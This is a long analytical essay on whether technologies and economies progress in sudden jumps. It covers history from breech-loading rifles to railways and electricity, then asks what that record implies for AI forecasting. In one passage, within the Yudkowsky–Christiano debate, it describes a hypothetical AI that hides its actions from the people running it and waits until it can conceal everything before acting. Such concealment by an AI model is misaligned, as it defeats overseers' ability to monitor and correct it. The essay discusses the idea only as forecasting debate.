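Breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the back of the barrel, performed well long before they had much effect. The Ferguson rifle, which the British army used in 1777, fired six or seven rounds a minute, compared with about four for a musket in trained hands. AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) concludes from a brief review that this was probably not a discontinuity, partly because some revolvers already existed. The Ferguson rifle was expensive and broke easily, and American Battlefield Trust's *A Glossary of Small Arms Across Three Wars* reports that only about 200 were made.

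The first army to adopt a breech-loader as its standard rifle was Prussia's, which introduced the needle gun in the 1840s. The needle gun fired about six rounds a minute, roughly the same as the breech-loader of 1777, so the important change was in how many soldiers could have such a rifle. Better manufacturing helped make wider use possible. Early breech-loaders tended to crack or burst until better metalworking and cartridges solved the problem in the nineteenth century, according to MLIT's *From Muzzle-Loaders to Breech-Loaders*, a page from Japan's transport and tourism ministry. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, adds that better manufacturing made these once very expensive guns much cheaper. Soldiers could also load a breech-loader while lying down, an advantage that firing rate doesn't measure. AI Impacts did not investigate whether these rifles caused a jump in overall military strength.

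The Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer, may have had a huge effect because an ordinary improvement made it affordable. It has operated on an industrial scale since 1913 and has supplied much of the nitrogen now in human bodies. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) reports that it used about 60% less energy than a method from eight years earlier. That earlier method had cut energy use by at least half in two years. At that pace, a further 60% cut would have taken less than three years, so the Haber process, which took eight, would have been behind the trend. However, AI Impacts has tentatively withdrawn its finding of no discontinuity because of a problem with the data.

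A steady fall in cost can make an invention important without any sudden jump in the cost itself. Suppose synthetic fertilizer costs $1,000 a ton and gets 10% cheaper each year, while equally good mined fertilizer stays at $500. After six years the synthetic version costs $531, and few farmers want it. After seven it costs $478, exactly on trend, and every farmer has a reason to switch.

The effects can still be gradual. If new factories can supply only another 5% of the market each year, the switch takes twenty years. If farmers also need new crop varieties to benefit from cheaper fertilizer, harvests will rise later still, much as factories had to be reorganized before electricity brought large gains. A researcher might find no jump in the cost of fertilizer, its total sales or the size of harvests, even though each farm switched in a single season.

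By one estimate, the sewing machine cut the time needed to make a man's shirt from 14 hours to 75 minutes. Based on a quick look at the evidence, AI Impacts suggests that the machine improved gradually and that most people bought one only once it became worth the money. If so, buyers would have experienced years of progress all at once.

### Whether continuity is in the eye of the analyst

The commenter who told Sempere that enough archival work can make anything look continuous also suggested asking whether a change is sudden for other large groups, given how quickly they can observe, decide and act. Even coronavirus cases follow a smooth curve, the commenter pointed out, but that was little help to people who weren't watching the curve or didn't understand what it meant. Similarly, steady progress in European ships might not have looked steady to the Aztecs or to Tokugawa Japan.

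Sempere replied that radar, which he had counted as a discontinuity, would pass this test, because German submarines became much less effective after radar was deployed. He granted that the complaint might apply to some of AI Impacts' work, such as its treatment of printing.

The commenter is right that a smooth curve doesn't guarantee time to react. If infections double every three days, they multiply about a thousandfold in a month and a millionfold in two. A government that needs two months to respond may be overwhelmed even if the growth rate never changes. Whether there is time to react depends on how the gap between the first clear warning and serious harm compares with the time needed to respond.

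However, the proposed test mixes changes in technology with differences in what people know. European ships could have astonished the Aztecs even if shipbuilding had not improved for a century. Counting such surprises would therefore reveal little about the base rate of jumps in technology.

Measured trends are also useful because people can follow them before they know how events will turn out. *Continuity assumptions*, an essay on AI risk, argues that if progress is continuous, overseers can notice an important variable rising more steeply and slow down or pause. After a jump, it may already be too late. This defense works only if someone is watching the right variable and has the power to act.

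Hindsight is a bigger problem when analysts choose the measure after the event. They can reduce it by deciding in advance which measures to follow and how large a change would count as a jump. Where data are missing, they should leave open whether a jump occurred. For penicillin, AI Impacts had numerical data on syphilis deaths and cases, but not on the full cost of treatment, where a jump was most likely.

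## Sudden inventions and gradual growth in economic history

In 1769 and 1770, British inventors patented an efficient steam engine and two machines for spinning cotton, the water frame and the spinning jenny. Yet current estimates of British output show no leap in the decades that followed. Economic historians have long argued about how sudden the Industrial Revolution was. Their work helps to answer whether a jump in one technology makes a whole economy jump, which studies of single technologies can't do.

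### Macroinventions and microinventions

Mokyr, in *The lever of riches* (1990), divided inventions into two kinds. In a macroinvention, "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent, emerges more or less ab nihilo" (from nothing). A microinvention is a small step that improves or adapts an existing technique. Mokyr counts the balloon, the spinning mule and chlorine bleaching as macroinventions. In gas lighting, he classes the "thermolamp" of the French inventor Philippe Lebon as the macroinvention, and the equipment that William Murdock and Samuel Clegg later built in Britain as microinventions.

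Small improvements need a new idea to build on, and a new idea usually works badly until people improve it. Edmund Cartwright's power loom, for example, had defects that greatly limited its use until Thomas Johnson and Richard Roberts improved it. Historians now generally explain the faster productivity growth of the 1820s as a delayed effect of macroinventions from the second half of the eighteenth century.

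Mokyr defines a macroinvention by its novelty, so it need not be a discontinuity. The balloon was a new way to leave the ground, but in 1783 it barely raised the altitude record.

Mokyr thought that macroinventions came largely from luck and inspiration and did not respond to economic conditions. Robert Allen disagreed in 2009, arguing that the great British inventions replaced expensive labor with capital and energy, and that nobody would have paid for years of experiments without expecting a return. A machine that costs £30 a year and replaces one worker is worth developing where workers earn £40 a year, but not where they earn £20. Allen also thought that macroinventors typically came from outside the trades they changed.

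In *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (2021), Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero tested these ideas on all 13,070 English patents granted from 1700 to 1850. They scored each patent by how often early engineering and legal publications and modern histories mention it, and by how often biographical dictionaries and similar sources mention its inventor. They counted the top 0.5%, about 65 patents, as macroinventions. James Watt's separate condenser, which made steam engines more efficient, had the highest score.

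If inventions arrive independently of one another at a given average rate, the yearly counts should vary only as much as chance implies. Clustering makes them vary more:

*variance = average × (1 + α × average)*

Here α is zero if there is no clustering. Nuvolari and his co-authors found clear clustering among microinventions but none among macroinventions, whose average rate changed only gradually. They take this as support for Mokyr's emphasis on luck. The result is also consistent with major inventions having a roughly constant chance of appearing each year. But a test with only 65 events in 151 years could easily miss moderate clustering.

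Macroinventions also tended to come first. By 1800 more than half of them had appeared, compared with 16% of the microinventions.

Allen's account was less accurate about who the inventors were. Outsiders were no more likely than others to produce a macroinvention, whereas engineers had about three times the odds. It was more accurate about labor saving. Among eighteenth-century macroinventions, 38% saved labor, compared with 15% of all patents, though the 38% is only 13 of 34 patents. Nuvolari and colleagues conclude that luck and economic incentives both mattered. Watt had his idea on a Sunday walk in 1765, but needed more than ten years of experiments to build a satisfactory engine.

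The scores measure reputation rather than performance, and they leave out inventions that nobody patented, such as the spinning mule. Some of the highest-scoring patents, including John Barber's for a gas turbine, had little economic effect at the time because nobody could yet make the inventions work well.

### How fast Britain grew

In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the standard estimates of British growth. Nicholas Crafts replaced them with much lower ones in 1985.

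| Period | Output, Deane and Cole | Output, Crafts | Output per person, Deane and Cole | Output per person, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1801 | 2.1% a year | 1.3% a year | 1.1% a year | 0.35% a year |
| 1801–31 | 3.1% a year | 2.0% a year | 1.6% a year | 0.5% a year |

Over the whole half-century, output per person doubled on the old figures and rose by only about a quarter on the new ones.

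Part of the correction was to prices, because Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to remove inflation from their figures. Another part was to older estimates of industrial production, which gave too much weight to the fastest-growing industries. From 1770 to 1815 cotton output grew 23-fold and iron output 4.5-fold, while most other industries grew between 1.4-fold and threefold. Walther Hoffmann, who compiled the older production index, had assumed that industries without data grew at the average rate of those with data. Knick Harley showed that this assumption doubled the effective weights of cotton and iron from 6% to 12% each.

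Suppose these weights are shares of industrial output in 1770 and every other industry grew 2.2-fold. Total industrial output then grows about 5-fold with Hoffmann's weights and 3.6-fold with the corrected ones, even though each industry grows by the same amount in both cases.

Crafts and Harley restated their case for gradual growth in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992). In a later paper, Crafts revised part of it because new research had found that Britain was already considerably more industrial in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. This implies that fewer people joined industry later, so more of the growth in industrial output must have come from higher output per worker. Industrial productivity therefore rose faster than he had thought in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. He considers the overall picture of gradual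 growth basically intact.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied to the gradualists in 1992 that national averages hide radical change in particular industries and regions. Deane and Cole's *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* had already raised the possibility that national totals obscure the factors that matter most. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the cotton industry could change radically while the national economy grew slowly.

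### A tenfold gain in a small sector

If a sector that accounts for 2% of an economy's output suddenly becomes ten times as productive, the effect on total output depends on how much more of the sector's product people want.

| What happens to the sector | Gain in total output |
|---|---|
| It makes the same quantity and releases 90% of its workers and equipment to other sectors | 1.8% |
| It makes ten times as much, and spending on it stays at 2% of the total | 4.7% |
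| It grows even more, and its share of spending rises steadily from 2% to 10% | 15% |

The second figure comes from a standard rule of growth accounting, which multiplies the sector's productivity gain in logarithms by its share of spending:

*gain in ln(total output) = 0.02 × ln(10) ≈ 0.046*

Spread over thirty years, this adds about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth, which historians could hardly detect in eighteenth-century data.

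AI Impacts' formula gives very different results for the same event depending on whether it is applied to one sector or to the whole economy. If the sector's productivity had been rising by 1% a year, a sudden tenfold gain would put it about 230 years ahead of trend. The same gain would put total output only about three and a half years ahead if the economy had been growing by 1.3% a year.

The first gain matters more if the sector keeps improving and growing. Once the sector accounts for 10% of spending, a second tenfold gain adds about 26% to total output, even if its share stays at 10%.

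### Electricity and other general purpose technologies

In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the name general purpose technologies to those that spread to most sectors, keep improving, and make it easier to invent new products and processes. Steam power, electricity and computers are common examples. Progress in the technology and in its uses encourage each other. For example, better electric motors make it worthwhile to design new machines, which increase the demand for better motors.

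This can also delay the benefits, because users have to change what they do. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used electricity to explain why measured productivity was growing so slowly despite rapid progress in microelectronics. Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. But according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, electric lighting and electric motors did not pass 50% on David's measures of adoption, or affect productivity growth, until the 1920s.

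David's main explanation was that factories built for water and steam power still worked, so replacing them did not pay. The owner of an old factory compares its running costs with the full cost of a new one. For example, if the old factory costs $100 per unit of output to run, and a new electric one costs $80 to run plus $30 for the building and equipment, the owner keeps the old one, because $100 is less than $110. When it wears out, another of the same kind would cost $130 including the building and equipment, so the owner builds an electric one instead. The better technology therefore spreads only as fast as the old factories wear out, unless its costs fall further.

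The first factories to switch to electricity also gained little. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried power from these to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings.

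Electricity was new in the 1880s and became important to productivity in the 1920s, but overall factory productivity did not jump in any single year in between. David's example shows that such a delay is possible, but other technologies may spread much faster if users need to change less.

### What the railways saved

Robert Fogel attacked a related assumption in the 1960s, that a technology must be economically important because everyone uses it. If railways had been only slightly cheaper than canals, they could have taken all the traffic while making the country hardly any richer. He therefore estimated what Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines as the extra cost of doing without an innovation everything that society did with it:

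*social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity after the innovation*

The estimated saving from railways depends heavily on the assumed alternative. If Americans in 1890 could have replaced railways only with wagons, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. But canals were much cheaper than wagons, and with canals as the alternative, railways saved only about 1% of national income on shipping farm products between regions. Fogel also studied shorter journeys within regions, and designed 37 extra canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that he thought would have been worth building without railways. His upper estimate of the saving for all freight was 4.7% of national output, or a little over one year of growth if the economy was growing by 4% a year.

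Some of Fogel's critics have argued that his figure is too high, and others that it is too low. Boyd and Walton pointed out in 1972 that his method assumes people would have shipped or traveled just as much at the old price. Someone who takes a train for $1 might never have paid $8 for a stagecoach, so counting a $7 saving exaggerates the benefit. Their correction reduced the estimated saving for passengers by 45%. The error grows with the size of the price fall. Leunig explains that the method works fairly well for microinventions but can greatly overstate the benefits of a macroinvention that cuts prices dramatically and creates most of its own demand.

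Other critics think Fogel's method leaves out large benefits. Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport let other industries grow and lower their costs, which could make the true benefit ten times as large. He named no industry where this had happened, but Leunig suggests the example of Sears, a mail-order company that needed quick, reliable delivery to sell thousands of products across the country.

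*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) measured a benefit of this general kind. In American counties from 1860 to 1880, manufacturers spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labor and capital for each dollar of revenue. The paper attributes the gap to distortions such as high markups and difficulty in borrowing, which kept factories smaller than they should have been. When railways gave a county better access to markets, its factories expanded, and the extra output was worth more than it cost. Fogel's method assumes that extra output is worth exactly what it costs, so his figure is no longer an upper bound when it is worth more. Boyd and Walton argued that a strong response to lower prices made his estimate too high, but in this case such a response adds to the benefit, as NYU's *Spotlight* on Rotemberg points out.

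Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railways, the United States would have lost 5.5% of its aggregate productivity in 1890 through this channel. Adding Fogel's estimate of 2.7% for direct transport costs brings the loss to about 8%, three times his figure. The loss rises to 27% if worse conditions would have kept away enough immigrants to leave the remaining workers as well off as they actually were. Much of that loss would come from a smaller population rather than poorer workers.

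Even 27% is not a discontinuity. Treated as a loss of national income, it equals about eight years of growth at 4% a year, and the railways took decades to build. Yet the effect on one part of the economy could be very large. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and that extra canals would have prevented only 13% of that loss. By their estimate, this corresponds to a loss of only 3.2% for the whole economy.

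### Waves of breakthrough patents

Researchers have also looked for sudden change in what inventors wrote. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. Unlike the citation-based measures of disruption, this works for the nineteenth century, when patents rarely cited one another. A patent scores highly if it resembles later patents more than earlier ones:

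*importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to patents of the previous five years*

The comparison gives more weight to words that were rare when the earlier patent appeared. "Alternating current" therefore counts heavily in Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent, though the phrase later became common. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing machine patent closely resembled sixteen patents from the next five years and none from the previous five. A randomly chosen oil lamp patent resembled five later patents and seven earlier ones.

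Kelly and his co-authors call the top 10% of patents breakthroughs. These came in three waves: in the mid-to-late nineteenth century, in the 1920s and 1930s, and since 1980. Electricity and transport drove the first wave in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity drove the second, and computers and communications drove the third.

About 250 famous patents scored higher on average than 74% of all patents. But the patents for pasteurization and Morse code scored in the bottom fifth, and when patenting surges in one field, as it did in software, the early patents in that field can look more influential than they were. The threshold is also low for a study of jumps. Counting one patent in ten as a breakthrough gives hundreds of thousands of breakthroughs, whereas Nuvolari and colleagues counted 65 macroinventions. The lower threshold may be one reason the American breakthroughs came in waves and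 the English macroinventions did not, though the periods also differ.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2018) report that the number of breakthroughs strongly predicts productivity. The latest wave fits this pattern less well. The economist Robert Gordon regards recent innovation as evolutionary and thinks this is why growth has slowed. According to Poets&Quants (2019), Kelly and his co-authors agree that productivity growth has slowed but consider the latest wave comparable to the earlier ones. If they are right, a burst of important inventions can coincide with slow growth, as it did in Britain before the 1820s.

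### When an economy could jump

The growth-accounting rule also gives the gain a sector would need to put the whole economy ten years ahead of trend. If output normally grows by 2% a year, that is 22% above trend. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the sector's share of spending stays constant and that everyone in it adopts the new method at once.

| Sector's share of the economy | Productivity gain needed |
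|---|---|
| 2% | 22,000-fold |
| 10% | 7.4-fold |
| 50% | 1.5-fold |

To cause a visible jump in one year's growth, a new method for a small sector would have to be almost impossibly good. A fairly ordinary improvement of 50% would be enough if it applied to half of all work and was adopted immediately, though immediate adoption would be harder to achieve than the improvement itself. If the improvement took forty years to spread, as electricity did in factories, it would add about half a percentage point a year to growth, and no single year would stand out.

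A forecaster therefore can't use how often technologies jump to estimate how often economies do. Smooth growth in national output is equally poor evidence that technology advanced smoothly, because a 230-year jump in a small sector would hardly change the total. To infer either from the other, a forecaster needs to know how much of the economy a technology can affect and how quickly people can start using it, and performance records include neither.

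## Whether the historical record is a fair guide to AI

AI Impacts applied its usual rules to two measures of AI performance, the rating of the best chess program and the error rate in an image recognition contest. Neither jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress. Some newer measures of AI ability improve so quickly that a ten-year jump is practically impossible, so the absence of one is weak evidence about whether AI can change suddenly.

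### Chess and image recognition

The Elo system rates chess players so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the results of their games. A player rated 120 points above an opponent should score about two thirds of the available game points, and a lead of 400 rating points means odds of ten to one. A steady yearly gain in Elo rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays the same.

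AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Progress was regular from 1984 to 2018, and the largest departure from trend, in 2008, was worth about four years of progress. (AI Impacts' page on AGI dates this jump to 2007 and puts it at slightly over five years.) Around the time of the jump, the association moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory, and a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program gained 120 points, which is about how much larger the Swedish jump was than the jumps in other rating lists, so the new hardware seems to explain only part of the jump.

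These ratings do not include Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it ran on special hardware. They also stop before the latest programs. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) has a similar series that runs to 2023, so someone could extend the test.

In image recognition, the famous advance was AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The best program in 2010 mislabeled 28.2% of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The 2011 winner mislabeled about 25.8%, and AlexNet 16.4%. On a linear trend, that is

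*(25.8 − 16.4) / (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 ≈ 3 years*

of unexpected progress. A percentage of errors is unlikely to fall in a straight line, though, because halving a 2% error rate is harder than going from 50% to 49%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore also tried the logarithm of the error rate, which gives 4 years, and its reciprocal, which gives 6.

This test is weak because the earlier trend is based on only one yearly change. If the 2011 winner had mislabeled 27.5% of the images instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been about 15 years ahead of the linear trend and would have counted as a moderate discontinuity, though not a very robust one.

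### Recent measures of general ability

The research group Epoch AI combines many AI test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was about 1.5 years ahead of the linear pace since GPT-4, by AI Impacts' formula. Faster progress followed, as it did after the Fairey Delta 2's airspeed record. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change of pace to April 2024, so o1-preview may have been part of a speed-up that had already begun.

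Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since then, roughly 90% faster than before. A ten-year jump would be about 150 points at the new pace, or 80 at the old one. The index rose by only 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so no single release in that period could have been ten years ahead at either pace.

Scores rose much more abruptly on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems have to work out how to solve unfamiliar environments. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

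AI Impacts' rules can't measure the July result, because only one earlier point exists. They can measure the September result, if the three scores are comparable. The score rose by about 7.4 points a month from March to July, then by 32.5 points in about six weeks. On a linear trend, GPT-6 Astra was only about three months ahead:

*32.5 / 7.4 − 1.4 ≈ 3 months*

Even that small lead depends on the scale. A percentage can't rise above 100, so steady improvement in ability tends to produce slow gains near 0%, fast gains in the middle and slow gains near the top. If the odds of solving a task grew about sevenfold each year, a score of 0.7% would rise to 5%, 27%, 73% and 95% over the next four years. GPT-6 Astra's score almost exactly matched the trend in the logarithm of the odds extrapolated from the first two scores.

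A model's score also depends on the software used to run the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A comparison that mixed the two setups would mistake a change in software for progress in the model.

### How large a ten-year jump would be

The research group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with 50% success. METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives one of 4.2 months, using METR's stricter standard of 80% success.

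| Size of jump | Gain if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Gain if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 5 years | 380-fold | 33,000-fold |
| 10 years | 145,000-fold | 1.1 billion-fold |

At the faster pace, a system with a one-hour horizon would need to jump to tasks that take a person more than 100,000 years before AI Impacts would count a moderate discontinuity. A sudden jump from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour working week could change which jobs AI can do, but the survey would leave it out because it would be less than two years ahead of trend.

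GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows the same problem on a measure of size. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns, while the largest language model of four months earlier had 17 billion. But the largest models had also grown about 11-fold in the previous year:

*ln(175 / 17) / ln(17 / 1.5) − 0.33 ≈ 0.6 years*

A tenfold increase put GPT-3 only about seven months ahead of trend. The increase was mainly in investment, and did not by itself show that the model had become unexpectedly good at anything.

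Even an enormous secret project might not have produced a ten-year jump in AI. In the discussion of Sempere's survey, one participant recalled that sudden spending had caused several of AI Impacts' discontinuities. Another imagined the United States spending $1 trillion on AI when ordinary projects cost about $100 million. The computing used in the largest AI projects had been growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold difference would have equaled slightly less than four years of growth. Both points can be right, because ships and towers were growing far more slowly than AI projects.

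### Which curve AI is following

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, questioned whether METR's time horizons are growing exponentially. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found that it was steepest in June 2025. If that curve is right, the yearly gains had already begun to shrink.

The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison isn't fair. The S-curve has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues chose them to minimize this error, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models more weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not replace it.

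Later models have exceeded the maximum of the S-curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5 was released two months after that point and has a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so a curve passing near it could never rise much above seven hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The S-curve never reaches 12 hours, so that model was infinitely far ahead of it, but the model was about one month ahead of a trend that starts at GPT-5 and doubles every four months.

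Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which progress comes from two sources:

*horizon ∝ base ability × (1 + c × reasoning ability)*

Base ability comes from larger models and better data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem before it answers, and *c* sets how much this adds. Each follows its own S-curve, but because the two multiply, reasoning can keep the total growing quickly after base ability levels off. A long series of such advances would look exponential as long as new ones kept arriving, much as successive devices kept computing on its exponential path.

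They estimated that base ability passed its steepest point of growth in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so the 12-hour result doesn't refute it. Testing the forecast will be hard because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### Progress that depends on a few ideas

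Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing. If most of the gains came from one or two ideas, the next idea might cause a jump. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed individual innovations from small models, and the resulting losses explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvement they could account for came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

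The transformer's advantage depended on scale, so it could grow for years after the invention. Suppose a new design's advantage doubles each time developers increase the computing they use tenfold, and they do this every two years. That one invention then raises measured efficiency by about 41% a year, and the graph rises smoothly. Merge sort behaves similarly, since its advantage grows with the length of the list.

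The same reasoning shows how a future idea could cause a jump. If someone had found that design only after computing had grown a millionfold, its first large-scale use would have brought the whole 64-fold advantage at once. AI developers now use far more computing than they did when the transformer appeared, so a similar idea could have a larger immediate effect. Nobody knows whether another such idea exists.

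### The case for using the record

AI Impacts argues that a large jump near AGI is unlikely because large jumps are rare in measures that people care about, and nobody has given a convincing reason why AGI should be an exception. It considers the question open and answers the main reasons for expecting an exception.

| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Intelligence may depend on one simple idea | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare |
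| Once one AGI exists, its owner can make many copies | The copies would replace slightly worse software that was already widespread |
| AI that improves AI could speed up its own progress | Feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate |
| A slight improvement could make AI better than people | Skills vary between people and tasks, so AI would not pass everyone at once |
| AI that matches people at every part of a job will far exceed them at some parts | People can usually use machines for those parts sooner |

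The reply about copying is persuasive. Copying can enlarge a jump that has already happened in the software, but it doesn't create one. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers overnight, but most of them already have one nearly as good.

The last reply in the table is weaker. A car that can drive safely in all conditions may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars take over. The Atlantic speed record jumped for a similar reason when aircraft gained enough range in 1919. AI Impacts also argued that such replacements must seldom cause large jumps, because the replacements are common and large jumps are rare. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. Its later survey found ten events that caused large robust discontinuities, and four of them seem to involve such a replacement.

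AI Impacts also argues that a technology's performance might jump while its value for money rises smoothly. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive. This requires manufacturers to know about the threshold in advance, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

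Christiano reasons from developers' incentives. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. Many well-funded people are trying to make AI useful, so they will already have taken most of the gains within reach. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, so even his gradual path would be extremely fast by historical standards.

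Whether growth of 19% a year would count as a discontinuity depends on which curve is used to extrapolate past growth. It would be far above the exponential trend of recent decades. But *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. Such a curve eventually predicts growth that fast.

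The argument from effort also depends on how a forecaster defines the field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many more had worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If a small group made a sudden advance in AI with an unusual method, a defender of steady progress could say that few people had been working on that method, even though many worked on AI. The argument is useful only if forecasters define the field before the advance.

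### The case against it

In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed most about whether a slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful. Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have forerunners, but denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have anything close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%. A nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed an hour before the first one that could, but it produced hardly any power. He says AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, added little to existing AI methods yet broke the trend in playing strength.

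A technology's effects can also change suddenly when its abilities cross a threshold. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but only its second version, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other methods. Yudkowsky's more worrying example is an AI that can hide its actions from the people running it. If it could hide only 95% of what it did, it would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting, so a small gain in ability would cause a large change in behavior.

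These examples show that small technical changes can have large effects, but not how often they do, because Yudkowsky chose examples that illustrate his point, much as AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump. AlphaGo is also a disputed example, because a sudden increase in spending on Go may explain its lead. AI Impacts had not investigated a similar claim about AlphaZero, a later program that mastered several games, but asked whether anyone had tried hard before to build one program for many games.

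Yudkowsky also objects to treating smooth progress as the default. He calls Christiano's case an argument from ignorance because, in his view, Christiano sets aside the examples that don't fit and then goes back to assuming that things change smoothly. Yudkowsky looks to other groups of cases, such as companies, and asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's market value, or which forerunner of Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions.

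Company valuations are a poor guide to technical performance. But companies may be a better reference class than bridges or superconductors for forecasting who will gain wealth or power from AI. The two men are partly forecasting different things, so no single base rate can settle both forecasts.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is more relevant to AI, but it is a single case. Yudkowsky argues that human brains differ little from those of chimpanzees, yet humans can build nuclear plants and chimpanzees can't do a tenth as much. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting either species for skill at technology. A quality that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, but AI developers will be improving usefulness directly.

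Yudkowsky answers that evolution still found a small change that opened up many abilities together, so such changes must be possible. This is a good reason not to rule out a jump, but it doesn't show that AI researchers will find such a change. They may first find many weaker methods that already do much of the useful work. AI Impacts adds that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. If so, the comparison with human evolution is weaker evidence of what a small improvement to a single AI system would do.

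Another objection is that forecasters could correctly predict a smooth trend in scores and still be surprised by what a system can do. Developers can often extend a trend in perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. But *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that nobody could have said in advance which perplexity would bring a given level of skill at chess. The level at which AI could kill everyone is equally unknown.

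This objection is strong against forecasts based on perplexity alone. It is weaker against measures such as METR's horizon, which track whether systems complete actual tasks, though even these can't show how a system would behave in untested situations. The objection also gives no reason to expect sudden rather than gradual change. If nobody knows which level matters, confidence in either outcome needs other evidence.

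### When AI does the research

Sempere noted that his probabilities might apply only while people are doing the research. Every rate from the historical record is per year of human work. If AI systems made research ten times as fast, a calendar year would contain as much progress as ten earlier years, and a 0.1% yearly chance of a large discontinuity would become about 1%.

The speed-up could itself also count as a discontinuity if progress became at least 11 times as fast between one yearly record and the next. The same speed-up spread over several years might never count as one, because the expected pace would rise along with the actual pace.

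Yudkowsky thinks the feedback from AI improving AI could be far stronger than anything in the record, because an AI system might run experiments on its own code, while people can't edit or copy their own minds. AI Impacts replies that the existence of a feedback loop doesn't show that it will be fast or last long. Research also takes computing power, experiments and money, and any of these could become the bottleneck. But we can't tell from the historical counts how strong the feedback will be, and the counts become less relevant as AI systems do more of the research.

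### How the estimate changes with the reference class

Sempere put the chance that AI would ever have a large robust discontinuity at about 30%, compared with 10% for technologies in general. If AI does have one, he put the yearly chance at 2% instead of 1%. He chose higher numbers for AI partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, but that reason now looks weak, since GPT-3 seems to have been roughly on trend. He said he had not adjusted the numbers in a principled way and might change them a good deal with more thought.

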